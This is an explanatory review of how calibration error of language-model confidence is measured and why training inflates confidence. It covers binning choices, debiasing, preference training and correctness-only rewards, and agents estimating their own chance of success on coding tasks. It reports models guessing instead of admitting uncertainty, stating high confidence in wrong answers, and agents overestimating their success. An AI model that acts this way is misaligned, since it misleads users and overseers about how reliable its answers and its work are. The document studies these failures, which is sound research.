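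Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, created such data by fitting smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers and drawing artificial test sets from the curves. They then compared each estimate with the error they had built in. Equal-count bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins for all three binned measures they tried. The advantage was largest when most confidences were near the top of the range. In that case, equal-width bins put nearly all the predictions in one bin and leave too few in the lower bins to estimate their accuracy well. These simulations support equal-count bins more strongly than the ranking experiments do, although they used continuously varying confidences, unlike those that language models write.

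### Ties

Cutting a list sorted by confidence into equal parts assumes that the order is meaningful, but when many answers have the same confidence, much of that order is arbitrary. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six language models for a confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers accounted for between 78% and 92% of its answers.

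Suppose a model gives eight answers a confidence of 0.75, and six of them are correct. Confidence equals accuracy, so the group has no calibration error. Now split the answers into two bins of four. If each bin gets one wrong answer, both have an accuracy of 0.75 and ACE is 0. If one bin gets both wrong answers, the accuracies are 1.00 and 0.50, and ACE is 0.25. Because all eight confidences are equal, the split depends only on the order in which the software lists the answers. In a random order, both wrong answers land in the same bin 43% of the time.

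Splitting a group of answers with the same confidence across bins can only raise the group's contribution to the calibration error, and has no effect when every piece errs in the same direction. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, was right on 79% of the answers to which it gave a confidence of 100. No piece of that group can be underconfident, so its contribution is the same wherever it is split. Splitting raises the error most for groups that are nearly calibrated, because their pieces can be overconfident or underconfident by chance.

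A range that mixes several groups can raise or lower the score. With five ranges of four, the ACE of the twenty answers can be anywhere between 0.10 and 0.26, depending on the order of the ties. *AssertBench* (2025), a test of whether models stand by their judgements, includes code that sorts the answers by confidence and cuts the list after every 50, so the order of tied answers depends on the sorting routine. A safer rule puts boundaries only between different confidence values and weights each range by the number of answers it holds. The ranges then no longer hold exactly equal numbers of answers. If a model uses only a few values, this rule may produce close to one range per value, which is reasonable for such data.

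Dai and Wang also scored the same answers with ten equal-width and ten equal-count bins. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the calibration error was 0.082 with equal widths and 0.051 with equal counts. For Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick, it was 0.115 with equal widths and 0.078 with equal counts. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that an equal-count bin can become very wide where confidences are sparse. Such a bin may pool answers whose errors cancel, which could explain the lower scores. When Dai and Wang asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20, the two methods gave calibration errors that differed by less than 0.01.

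### Small samples

Even without ties, a binned error is usually too high when the bins hold few answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives five answers a confidence of 0.90. Five answers can have an accuracy of 1.00, 0.80, 0.60 and so on, but never 0.90, so the gap is at least 0.10. Weighting each possible gap by its probability gives

0.59 × 0.10 + 0.33 × 0.10 + 0.07 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.50 + … ≈ 0.12.

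The model has no calibration error, yet its expected gap is 0.12. With 50 answers the expected gap is 0.03, and with 500 it is 0.01. Averaging over more bins doesn't remove the problem, because the gaps are absolute values, so a bin that is too high by chance doesn't cancel one that is too low.

By the same calculation, a perfectly calibrated model that reported the same four confidences on twenty answers would have an expected ACE of 0.12, and would score 0.19 or more about one time in ten. The ACE alone is therefore weak evidence that the model is miscalibrated. The highest group is stronger evidence, because a model whose 0.98 confidence is accurate would get three or fewer of five such answers right only 0.4% of the time. ACE averages that group with the others, which dilutes the clearest sign of overconfidence in the data.

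Roelofs and colleagues found that this upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes them the hardest to recognise. They also simulated how often a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect real miscalibration. With fewer than 500 predictions, the test could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 predictions, far more than many evaluations of language models include.

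Binning can also make the measured error too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out. With unlimited data this is the only bias left, so the binned error can't be too high. With a finite test the two biases work in opposite directions. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test, and also depends on the model's confidences and its unknown calibration curve.

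### Correcting the estimate

A debiased estimator subtracts the part of each gap that chance would produce. The correction is simplest for squared gaps. If a bin holds n_b answers, sampling noise adds a(1 − a)/n_b to its expected squared gap, where a is the true accuracy. Putting the measured accuracy in place of a, and n_b − 1 in place of n_b, gives an unbiased estimate of that amount:

debiased error = √( Σ (n_b/N) × [ (acc(b) − conf(b))² − acc(b)(1 − acc(b))/(n_b − 1) ] ).

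For the twenty answers in four ranges, the ordinary root-mean-square error is 0.22 and the debiased one is 0.10. The debiased error is set to zero if the sum under the root is negative. The correction is unreliable in very small bins. All five answers at 0.82 were right, so the formula estimates the noise in that bin as zero, although a model with an accuracy of 0.82 could easily get five out of five right.

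Roelofs and colleagues recommend either this debiased estimator, which comes from research on weather forecasts, or ECESweep, their own rule for choosing the number of bins, applied to equal-count bins. With equal-count bins, ECESweep stops at two bins instead of five for the twenty answers, which gives an error of 0.14 with absolute gaps. In their realistic simulations, the average size of the bias was about 30% smaller with ECESweep than with the debiased estimator, but the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models.

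They also used each estimate to choose among three correction methods for ten real classifiers, and compared each choice with the method that had the lowest error according to their fitted curves. ECESweep led to the same choice in seven cases, and the usual ECE with 15 equal-width bins in only three. They justify the sweep by arguing that the accuracy of a sensibly trained classifier should not fall as its confidence rises, so any drop in a finite test is probably noise. This argument is weaker when the confidence is a number that a language model writes as text.

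Other methods replace the bins with a smooth curve. A kernel estimator calculates the accuracy at each confidence from all the answers, giving more weight to those with similar confidence. The kernel estimator that Roelofs and colleagues tried had the smallest bias for perfectly calibrated models, but by far the largest in their realistic simulations. They suspect that its setting for how similar the confidences must be suited only the artificial data in the original study.

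Kängsepp and colleagues prove that ordinary ECE is equivalent to fitting a curve to the test data and measuring its average distance from the diagonal, so no choice of bins is neutral. Within each bin, the curve rises at 45 degrees, at the height that minimises the Brier score. More bins make the curve more flexible and more likely to fit noise. They therefore propose choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, which means fitting the curve to part of the test data and checking it on the rest. In their experiments, curves from standard recalibration methods were typically closer to the true relation between confidence and accuracy than binned diagrams.

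Smooth calibration error does without an estimated curve. Let Z again be an answer's outcome minus its confidence q. The measure is the largest value of

average of f(q) × Z

over all functions f that stay between −1 and 1 and never change faster than q itself. Tied answers always have the same f(q), so their order is irrelevant, and a small change in confidence can change the score only slightly. The cost is that opposite errors at neighbouring confidences still largely cancel. The twenty answers have a smooth calibration error of 0.105, hardly more than the overall gap of 0.10, because f can change by only 0.16 between 0.82 and 0.98.

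*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) addresses a different defect. The usual measures do not reliably reward a model for reporting its true probabilities on a finite test. In one comparison, the usual error reversed its ranking of predictors when the number of bins changed from five to 2,000, while the proposed measures kept the same order. The result holds for predictors that are already approximately calibrated.

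### How language-model studies use ACE

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) reports the one-outcome form of ACE with 20 ranges. The study tested whether models could pick the true statement from sets such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", and computed confidence from the probabilities of the statements. For Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, the ACE was 0.114 with one phrasing of each fact. It fell to 0.034 when the researchers averaged the confidence over five phrasings, counting zero for any phrasing that led to a different answer.

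With 7,731 facts, each range held about 387, so chance alone would give a calibrated model an ACE of at most about 0.02. That is small next to the drop from 0.114 to 0.034, but it matters for closer comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, the ACE was 0.048 for the average over phrasings and 0.040 for the lead of the most probable option over the second. The Brier scores differed much more, and in the opposite direction, at 0.076 for the average and 0.126 for the lead. Kissling and colleagues sensibly gave no ACE for the share of phrasings that led to the same answer, because that score takes only a few values and so produces many ties.

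Noise inflates ECE more in smaller tests. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 19 language models with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted label. They used at most 500 texts per task and 15 equal-width bins. Jev had a median ECE of 0.157, and the best language model 0.066. If 500 confidences near 0.70 could be spread evenly over 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.06. The actual inflation is probably lower, because real confidences vary more and those that language models write usually fill only a few bins. It may also be lower for the language models than for Jev, if Jev's probabilities cover more of the scale. The difference between 0.157 and 0.066 is probably too large for noise to explain, but 0.066 is not a precise measurement.

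### What to report

Readers need to know the bin rule to interpret a calibration error. The rule covers the number of bins, whether they have equal widths or equal counts, and how ties are handled. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets the number of equal-count bins at log₂ N + 1, rounded up and never less than five, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 answers. Using a formula makes it harder to choose a number that flatters the results, but it does not remove the small-sample bias. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measures calibration error on the same data under five bin rules. The error of the original confidences ranged from 0.133 to 0.156, and two corrected versions kept the same order under every rule.

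A table in Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, shows why the formula also matters. For one version of Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, it lists an ECE of 0.317 and a root-mean-square error of 0.071. With the same answers and bins, the root-mean-square error can't be lower than the ECE, so the two columns must differ in definition or scale.

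The report should also give the number of answers and how many had no usable confidence. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, verbalized confidence was available for 1,166 answers and a measure based on repeated sampling for 2,451, so the fair comparison used only the 842 questions that had all the signals. On those questions, verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.037 with 15 bins, compared with 0.050 for an internal probe. With ten bins, the two were almost equal, at 0.033 and 0.034.

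An interval shows how uncertain a calibration score is. The usual way to compute one is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test answers, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score each time. Dai and Wang used 10,000 such samples for their metrics. For binned errors, the bootstrap interval tends to be too high, because resampling adds noise to gaps that noise has already inflated. It also helps to simulate the scores a perfectly calibrated model would get, by keeping the confidences and randomly marking each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence. A standard interval works for the signed gap between average confidence and accuracy, because that gap is an ordinary average.

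The Brier score and AUROC complete the report, because no calibration error shows whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For the twenty answers, a full report would look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Sample | 20 answers, all with a confidence |
| Bin rule | Four equal-count ranges, no ties split |
| ACE, one-outcome form | 0.19 (0.12 expected under perfect calibration) |
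| Average confidence minus accuracy | +0.10 (95% interval about −0.11 to +0.31) |
| Brier score | 0.209 (0.210 for always reporting 0.70) |
| AUROC | 0.56 |

The interval includes zero, so twenty answers are too few to establish that the model is overconfident overall. The last two rows show that the model's confidence is barely more informative than reporting 0.70 every time, a problem that recalibration alone would not solve.

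## Why training pulls confidence away from accuracy

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The resulting base model is often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good responses and usually finish with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more probable. Most of the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy appears in these later stages.

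### Pretraining favors accurate probabilities

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each token in the text is −log of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a phrase continues with "yes" in a share p of cases, and the model gives "yes" a probability of q. The average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so it is lowest when q equals p. If p is 0.6, the loss is 0.696 at q = 0.7 and 0.673 at q = 0.6, so training pushes an overconfident q down. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) concludes that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning promote calibration, provided that the training data represent the task. This condition matters because the loss compares the model's probabilities with the text, not the facts. If most of the text repeats a misconception, a model that matches the text perfectly will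 still be overconfident in that misconception.

The argument works best when a single token is the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice test. For longer answers, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence by sample agreement, the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. Suppose that share is 70% on questions where the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its loss by making every wording of that answer slightly less probable. They argue that pretraining should already have made any such improvement that is easy to learn. But the model has to make this adjustment from the first token onwards, so before it starts writing it must predict which answer it will reach. That is plausible for an answer of one word or one sentence, but much less so for an answer at the end of a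 long calculation.

They proved that calibration is equivalent to the absence of such improvements. For the other steps of the argument, they proved only weaker, related claims. Their experiments covered models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Base models that reasoned step by step were not, and neither were instruction-tuned models, regardless of how they answered.

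### Why a calibrated base model still makes errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a calibrated base model must make some errors even if its training text contains none. The proof compares writing a valid text with judging whether a given text is valid.

Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| members. The judging task draws half its examples from the training text, which is all valid, and half from E, with every error equally likely. Any language model can act as the judge. It labels a text valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise labels it an error. The result is

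error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate of the judge) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to texts above the threshold.

The judge can make mistakes by accepting errors or by rejecting valid texts. Every error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a tenth of all errors, the model must write those errors at least a tenth of the time. If it rejects a tenth of the training distribution, then a tenth of the model's output, to within δ, must also fall below the threshold. Valid texts below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold consists of errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts and errors each make up half of the judging task.

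Birthdays that never appear in the training text illustrate the bound. A model with no information about a person does best by giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge classifies every date as wrong, including the right one, and misclassifies half of its examples. With one valid date and 364 wrong ones for each person, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%, and the model is wrong 364 times out of 365.

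A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. If that reply never follows such questions in the training text, δ would be 1, and the bound would no longer require any errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that every language model must make false statements. A system that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise writes "I don't know" avoids them, but its output doesn't match the distribution of the training text.

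A real model has seen some birthdays and not others. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it has missed using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, about 20% of birthday questions from the same distribution will concern people whose birthdays are absent from it. A base model should then make errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. These errors fall mainly on the absent people. The people mentioned once are counted only to estimate how many are absent.

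The full theorem subtracts several corrections from this 20%, including one that depends on the number of training examples N:

(35 + 6 ln N)/√N.

With δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million birthday examples and 18% for 100 million. The theorem also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that each has only one wording, and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher because real training text contains errors.

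Their condition on δ is much weaker than requiring a low ECE, because it compares probabilities at a single threshold. They argue that pretraining keeps δ small, since otherwise multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a constant would reduce the loss. More importantly, a model can make errors without being overconfident. In the birthday example, the model's confidence in any date and its accuracy are both 1/365. Pretraining therefore explains why the model gives false dates, but not why it would be highly confident in them.

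Asking a chatbot the same question several times can still reveal its uncertainty after training. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Agreement among the answers would have been low, although each reply gave its date with no sign of doubt.

### How preference training raises confidence

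In 2023 OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) made a similar comparison for six open models on MMLU. It tested each instruction-tuned model twice, once with the plain prompt used for the base model and once in the chat format of a normal conversation. The table shows the ECE of the answer probabilities.

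| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, and the chat format added another 2.7 points to ECE. The study describes these scores as covering all four options, but one of the accompanying Brier scores, 0.416, is too high for an average over four options, so the figures probably describe only the chosen answer. Instruction tuning usually combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and the table does not show which of the two raised ECE.

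One explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The essay *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that people often choose a confident, slightly wrong response over an accurate one that hedges, because the confident one looks more complete. Reward models then learn the same preference.

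Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects reward models' scores. They took pairs of responses in which people had chosen one and rejected the other, and added a random confidence from 0 to 10. When they compared two copies of the same response, one with a confidence from 7 to 10 and one with a confidence from 0 to 3, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether people had chosen or rejected the response. A language model trained on these scores gets higher rewards by stating high confidence in every answer, right or wrong.

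Leng and colleagues also compared language models before and after preference training. On commonsense questions, the models' stated confidences were spread over much of the scale before training but were mostly near the top afterward. They note that preference data rarely include explicit confidence scores. The reward models may therefore have treated higher numbers as a general sign of a better response, without a specific preference for confident writing.

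Reinforcement learning also changes the probabilities of the answers themselves. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a model that gives answer A with probability a earns on average

0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a.

The expected reward is highest when a, the probability that the model answers A, is 1, whereas cross-entropy loss would have kept a at 0.6. Training therefore pushes a towards 1, and the model's sampled answers agree more often, but accuracy on these questions rises no higher than 60%. The same happens when the reward comes from people's preferences. Developers usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point, so a may stop short of 1.

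Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model, can have a similar effect. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.195 for a DPO-trained model and attributes such miscalibration to "preference collapse", in which the model neglects alternative answers that might be correct.

Xie and colleagues give the same general explanation, but their experiment only partly supports it. They further trained one model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same data. Its average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.135 with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to 0.117 with DPO, and to 0.034 with supervised fine-tuning. Neither reward-based method made ECE worse, though DPO reduced AUROC from 0.806 to 0.785.

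The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, which may have caused most of its miscalibration. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE after GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy. With GRPO, accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. With DPO, accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6. Higher accuracy may therefore explain most of the drop in ECE with GRPO, but less of the drop with DPO. The success of supervised fine-tuning is easier to explain, because the training data included questions about whether an answer was correct, and cross-entropy loss on a "yes" or "no" reply directly favors an accurate probability.

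Asking chat models from 2023 to state their confidence as a number seemed to avoid much of the damage to calibration. In the comparison by Tian and colleagues, verbalized confidence often had about half the ECE of sample agreement. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, the ECE was 0.024 for verbalized confidence and 0.078 for sample agreement. But in later tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, stated percentages had a higher ECE than P(True) in all six tuned models.

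The two studies measured confidence differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues measured confidence in the model's preferred answer, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence in each of the four options, three of which were always wrong. A model that expresses high confidence in any answer it is given does very badly on the second test. In the chat format, the confidences for the four options added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method, instead of 100%. Stated percentages were also poorly calibrated in the base models, with an ECE between 0.17 and 0.52, so preference training cannot be the only cause.

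### The incentive to guess

Many developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, using a correctness-only reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p, and "I don't know" gets 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if the model is guessing someone's birthday with a 1/365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks create the same incentive because they give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

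Under this grading, a useful change can lower the score, as the twenty answers from the earlier sections show. The model gets 14 of the 20 right, for a score of 70%. If it declined the five questions on which its confidence is 0.50, it would make three errors instead of six but lose two right answers, so its score would fall to 60%.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading scale might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing false statements. They propose telling models in advance how confident they should be before answering. Their survey covers how benchmarks are scored. The claim that these scores shape training is a plausible inference, since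 developers compete on the same benchmarks.

OpenAI illustrates the problem with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that counts declined questions separately from wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), published that September, compares an older small model with a newer one:

| SimpleQA result | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
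| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |

Ranking by accuracy alone puts o4-mini slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini made almost three times as many errors. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right, so the newer model was more selective about what it answered. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change came from different rewards.

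Greater reasoning ability does not reliably solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined more questions than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o, and suggests that they may have used reasoning to recognise what they didn't know. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined almost no questions.

### No reward for an accurate number

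Rewarding only correctness also gives a model no incentive to state its confidence accurately. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 on average, whether the model states a confidence of 0.60 or 0.99. The stated confidence may therefore stay where earlier training left it, or shift as a side effect of other changes.

Guessing instead of abstaining and misstating confidence are separate problems, and either can occur without the other. A model that guesses every birthday it is asked for, with a stated confidence of 1/365 each time, is perfectly calibrated. A model that declines half of its questions and states 99% confidence on the rest is badly overconfident if half of those answers are wrong. Penalising wrong answers would discourage guessing but would not reward accurate confidence. Scoring the stated confidence against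 whether the answer is correct would reward accuracy in that number, but would not by itself reward the model for saying "I don't know".

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on three small open models. Correctness-only reward produced the most overconfidence, while two rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated confidence in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. One would expect the same results if correctness-only reward merely left already inflated confidence unchanged, so the comparison alone cannot show that it raised confidence.

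Rewarding only correctness directly affects a model's answer probabilities, unlike its stated confidence, because it favors giving the most promising answer every time. Giving nearly the same answer in every sample and stating 95% confidence can therefore have different causes, and correcting one of these confidences does not necessarily correct the other.

### Causes at the time of asking

Some of the gap arises only when someone asks a model to state its confidence. Most of the numbers models state are high and hardly vary between questions. This is a greater problem than their tendency to round, since rounding to the nearest 5% changes a confidence by at most 2.5 points, far too little to explain a gap of 20. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* finds that repeating the same few values also obstructs later training, because training then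 has few chances to reinforce other values that would get a higher reward.

The prompt can affect calibration as much as the choice of model. Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 science questions and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of its verbalized confidence. The ECE was 0.234 when the prompt asked for one guess and its probability together, 0.340 when it asked for the probability in a second turn, and 0.065 when it asked for four guesses, each with a probability. The researchers compare the benefit of several guesses to the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

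Confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question and an answer, with the answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. On MMLU, average confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings such as "very high". They call this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, should instead raise confidence in the user's answers.

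This test put each of the four options in the model's turn, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers attributed to it. The wording also differed slightly, since one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". But the bias also appeared on mathematics problems and open questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer, which takes few extra resources and no training.

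Reasoning before answering also makes a model's confidence harder to measure. Once a model has written out a calculation that ends in 42, the probability of "42" as its final answer is close to 1 whether or not the calculation is right, because that probability measures agreement with the preceding text. Repeating the whole calculation several times and measuring how often the answers agree avoids this problem, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that this agreement was not reliably calibrated either, even in base models.

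Reasoning seems to have had less effect on stated confidence, at least in 2023. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its confidence in a second turn, having it reason first reduced ECE from 0.340 to 0.323 on science questions and from 0.131 to 0.110 on trivia. Asking for the answer and confidence together, without reasoning, still gave lower ECE on both. GPT-3.5 had no special training in long reasoning, so these figures may not apply to models that have.

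### How large the gap is in recent frontier models

Developers rarely publish calibration results, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that calibration deteriorates because developers don't measure it. Results from independent studies vary widely, but the studies' tasks and measures differ too much to rank the models. In 2026, Dai and Wang reported an ECE of 0.082 for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, and Wang and colleagues reported 0.235 for Gemini-2.5-Pro on scientific claims.

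GPT-5.2's stated confidence still depends on whether the answer appears in its own turn or the user's. In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported that on MMLU, its stated percentages were 11 points higher and its verbal ratings 22 points higher when the answer appeared in its own turn. ECE rose by 0.087 and 0.113 respectively. An evaluation that presents answers as the user's could therefore make the model look considerably better calibrated than it is in ordinary conversation.

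On some tasks, a model's stated confidence gives almost no information about whether its answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six frontier models could infer an author's age from their writing. For five of the six, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between models, so the stated confidence mainly indicated which model had produced it. The task is narrow and unusual, but the result is a reason to check, for each model and each kind of question, whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy at all.

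## Predicting success on tasks with many steps

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by running commands, reading the results and choosing the next action, often for dozens of steps. An estimate of whether it will complete the task must cover the whole sequence of actions, including those it has yet to choose. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) calls this estimate P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", after the P(IK) of Kadavath and colleagues.

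Small overestimates of success on each step can produce a large overestimate for the whole task. Suppose an agent attempts tasks with twenty steps, succeeds at each step 95% of the time regardless of how the others went, and can't repair a failed step. It will complete 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of such tasks. If it assumed a 99% success rate per step, it would predict 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so an error of 4 percentage points per step becomes an error of 46 points for the task. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the last. They put the failure rate per request at 3% to 6%. Compounding that rate over twenty requests reproduces the share of chains that the agents completed without an error, which ranged from 28% to 56%.

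An agent can estimate its chance of success before, during or after a task. If it is calibrated throughout, its average estimate at each stage, taken over many tasks, equals the share of tasks it completes. As work proceeds, its estimates should rise on tasks that will succeed and fall on those that will fail, but the average should stay the same. If the average rises or falls, the estimates were miscalibrated at some stage.

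### Before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems whose solutions change 107 lines on average. Three models attempted each task. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but not run any code. Before the attempt, it had only the task description and the files. During the attempt, it also had the steps taken so far. Afterwards, it had the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In another variant, the prompt told the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

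| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Plain review of the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Review that looks for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, plain review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
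| AUROC, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the patch raised the average estimate only for GPT-5.2-Codex, and by just 3 points. More importantly, it didn't help the models tell good patches from bad ones. Estimates made beforehand had a slightly higher AUROC for all three models, but the differences were not statistically significant. For Claude, the 95% interval was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Kaddour and colleagues call the consistent direction suggestive. But three independent differences would all point the same way by chance one time in four, and these came from the same 100 tasks.

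Asking several models would not have helped much either. With 50% as the dividing line, the three models made the same prediction beforehand for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

The average estimates fell during the work, by about as much on tasks that the agent went on to solve as on those it failed. Claude's average fell slightly more on the solved tasks, by 46 points compared with 38, and ended below its actual success rate. A fall by itself would be reasonable for estimates that started too high, but only Gemini's estimates became better at separating solved tasks from failed ones, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

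Looking for bugs reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, a reviewer gave a one-line patch that failed an 85% chance of success because it resembled the neighbouring code. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after finding that another function would still leave out the new field.

Kaddour and colleagues conclude that this prompt gives the best calibration. Its estimates are better calibrated than the others made before or after the work, but GPT's estimates three-quarters of the way through and Claude's estimates halfway through each had an ECE of 0.19. These values were low because the estimates were falling and happened to be near the success rate at those points.

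A lower ECE also doesn't show that the reviewer found real faults. Looking for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so subtracting a constant from every estimate would have worked as well. Estimates fell more on failed patches for Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8), but neither difference was significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). The search also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. The Brier scores with the search were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, still worse than the 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 from always reporting each model's success rate.

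### Estimates by the agent doing the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had five OpenAI models and five Claude models attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark than SWE-bench Pro. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of finishing the task successfully. It gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

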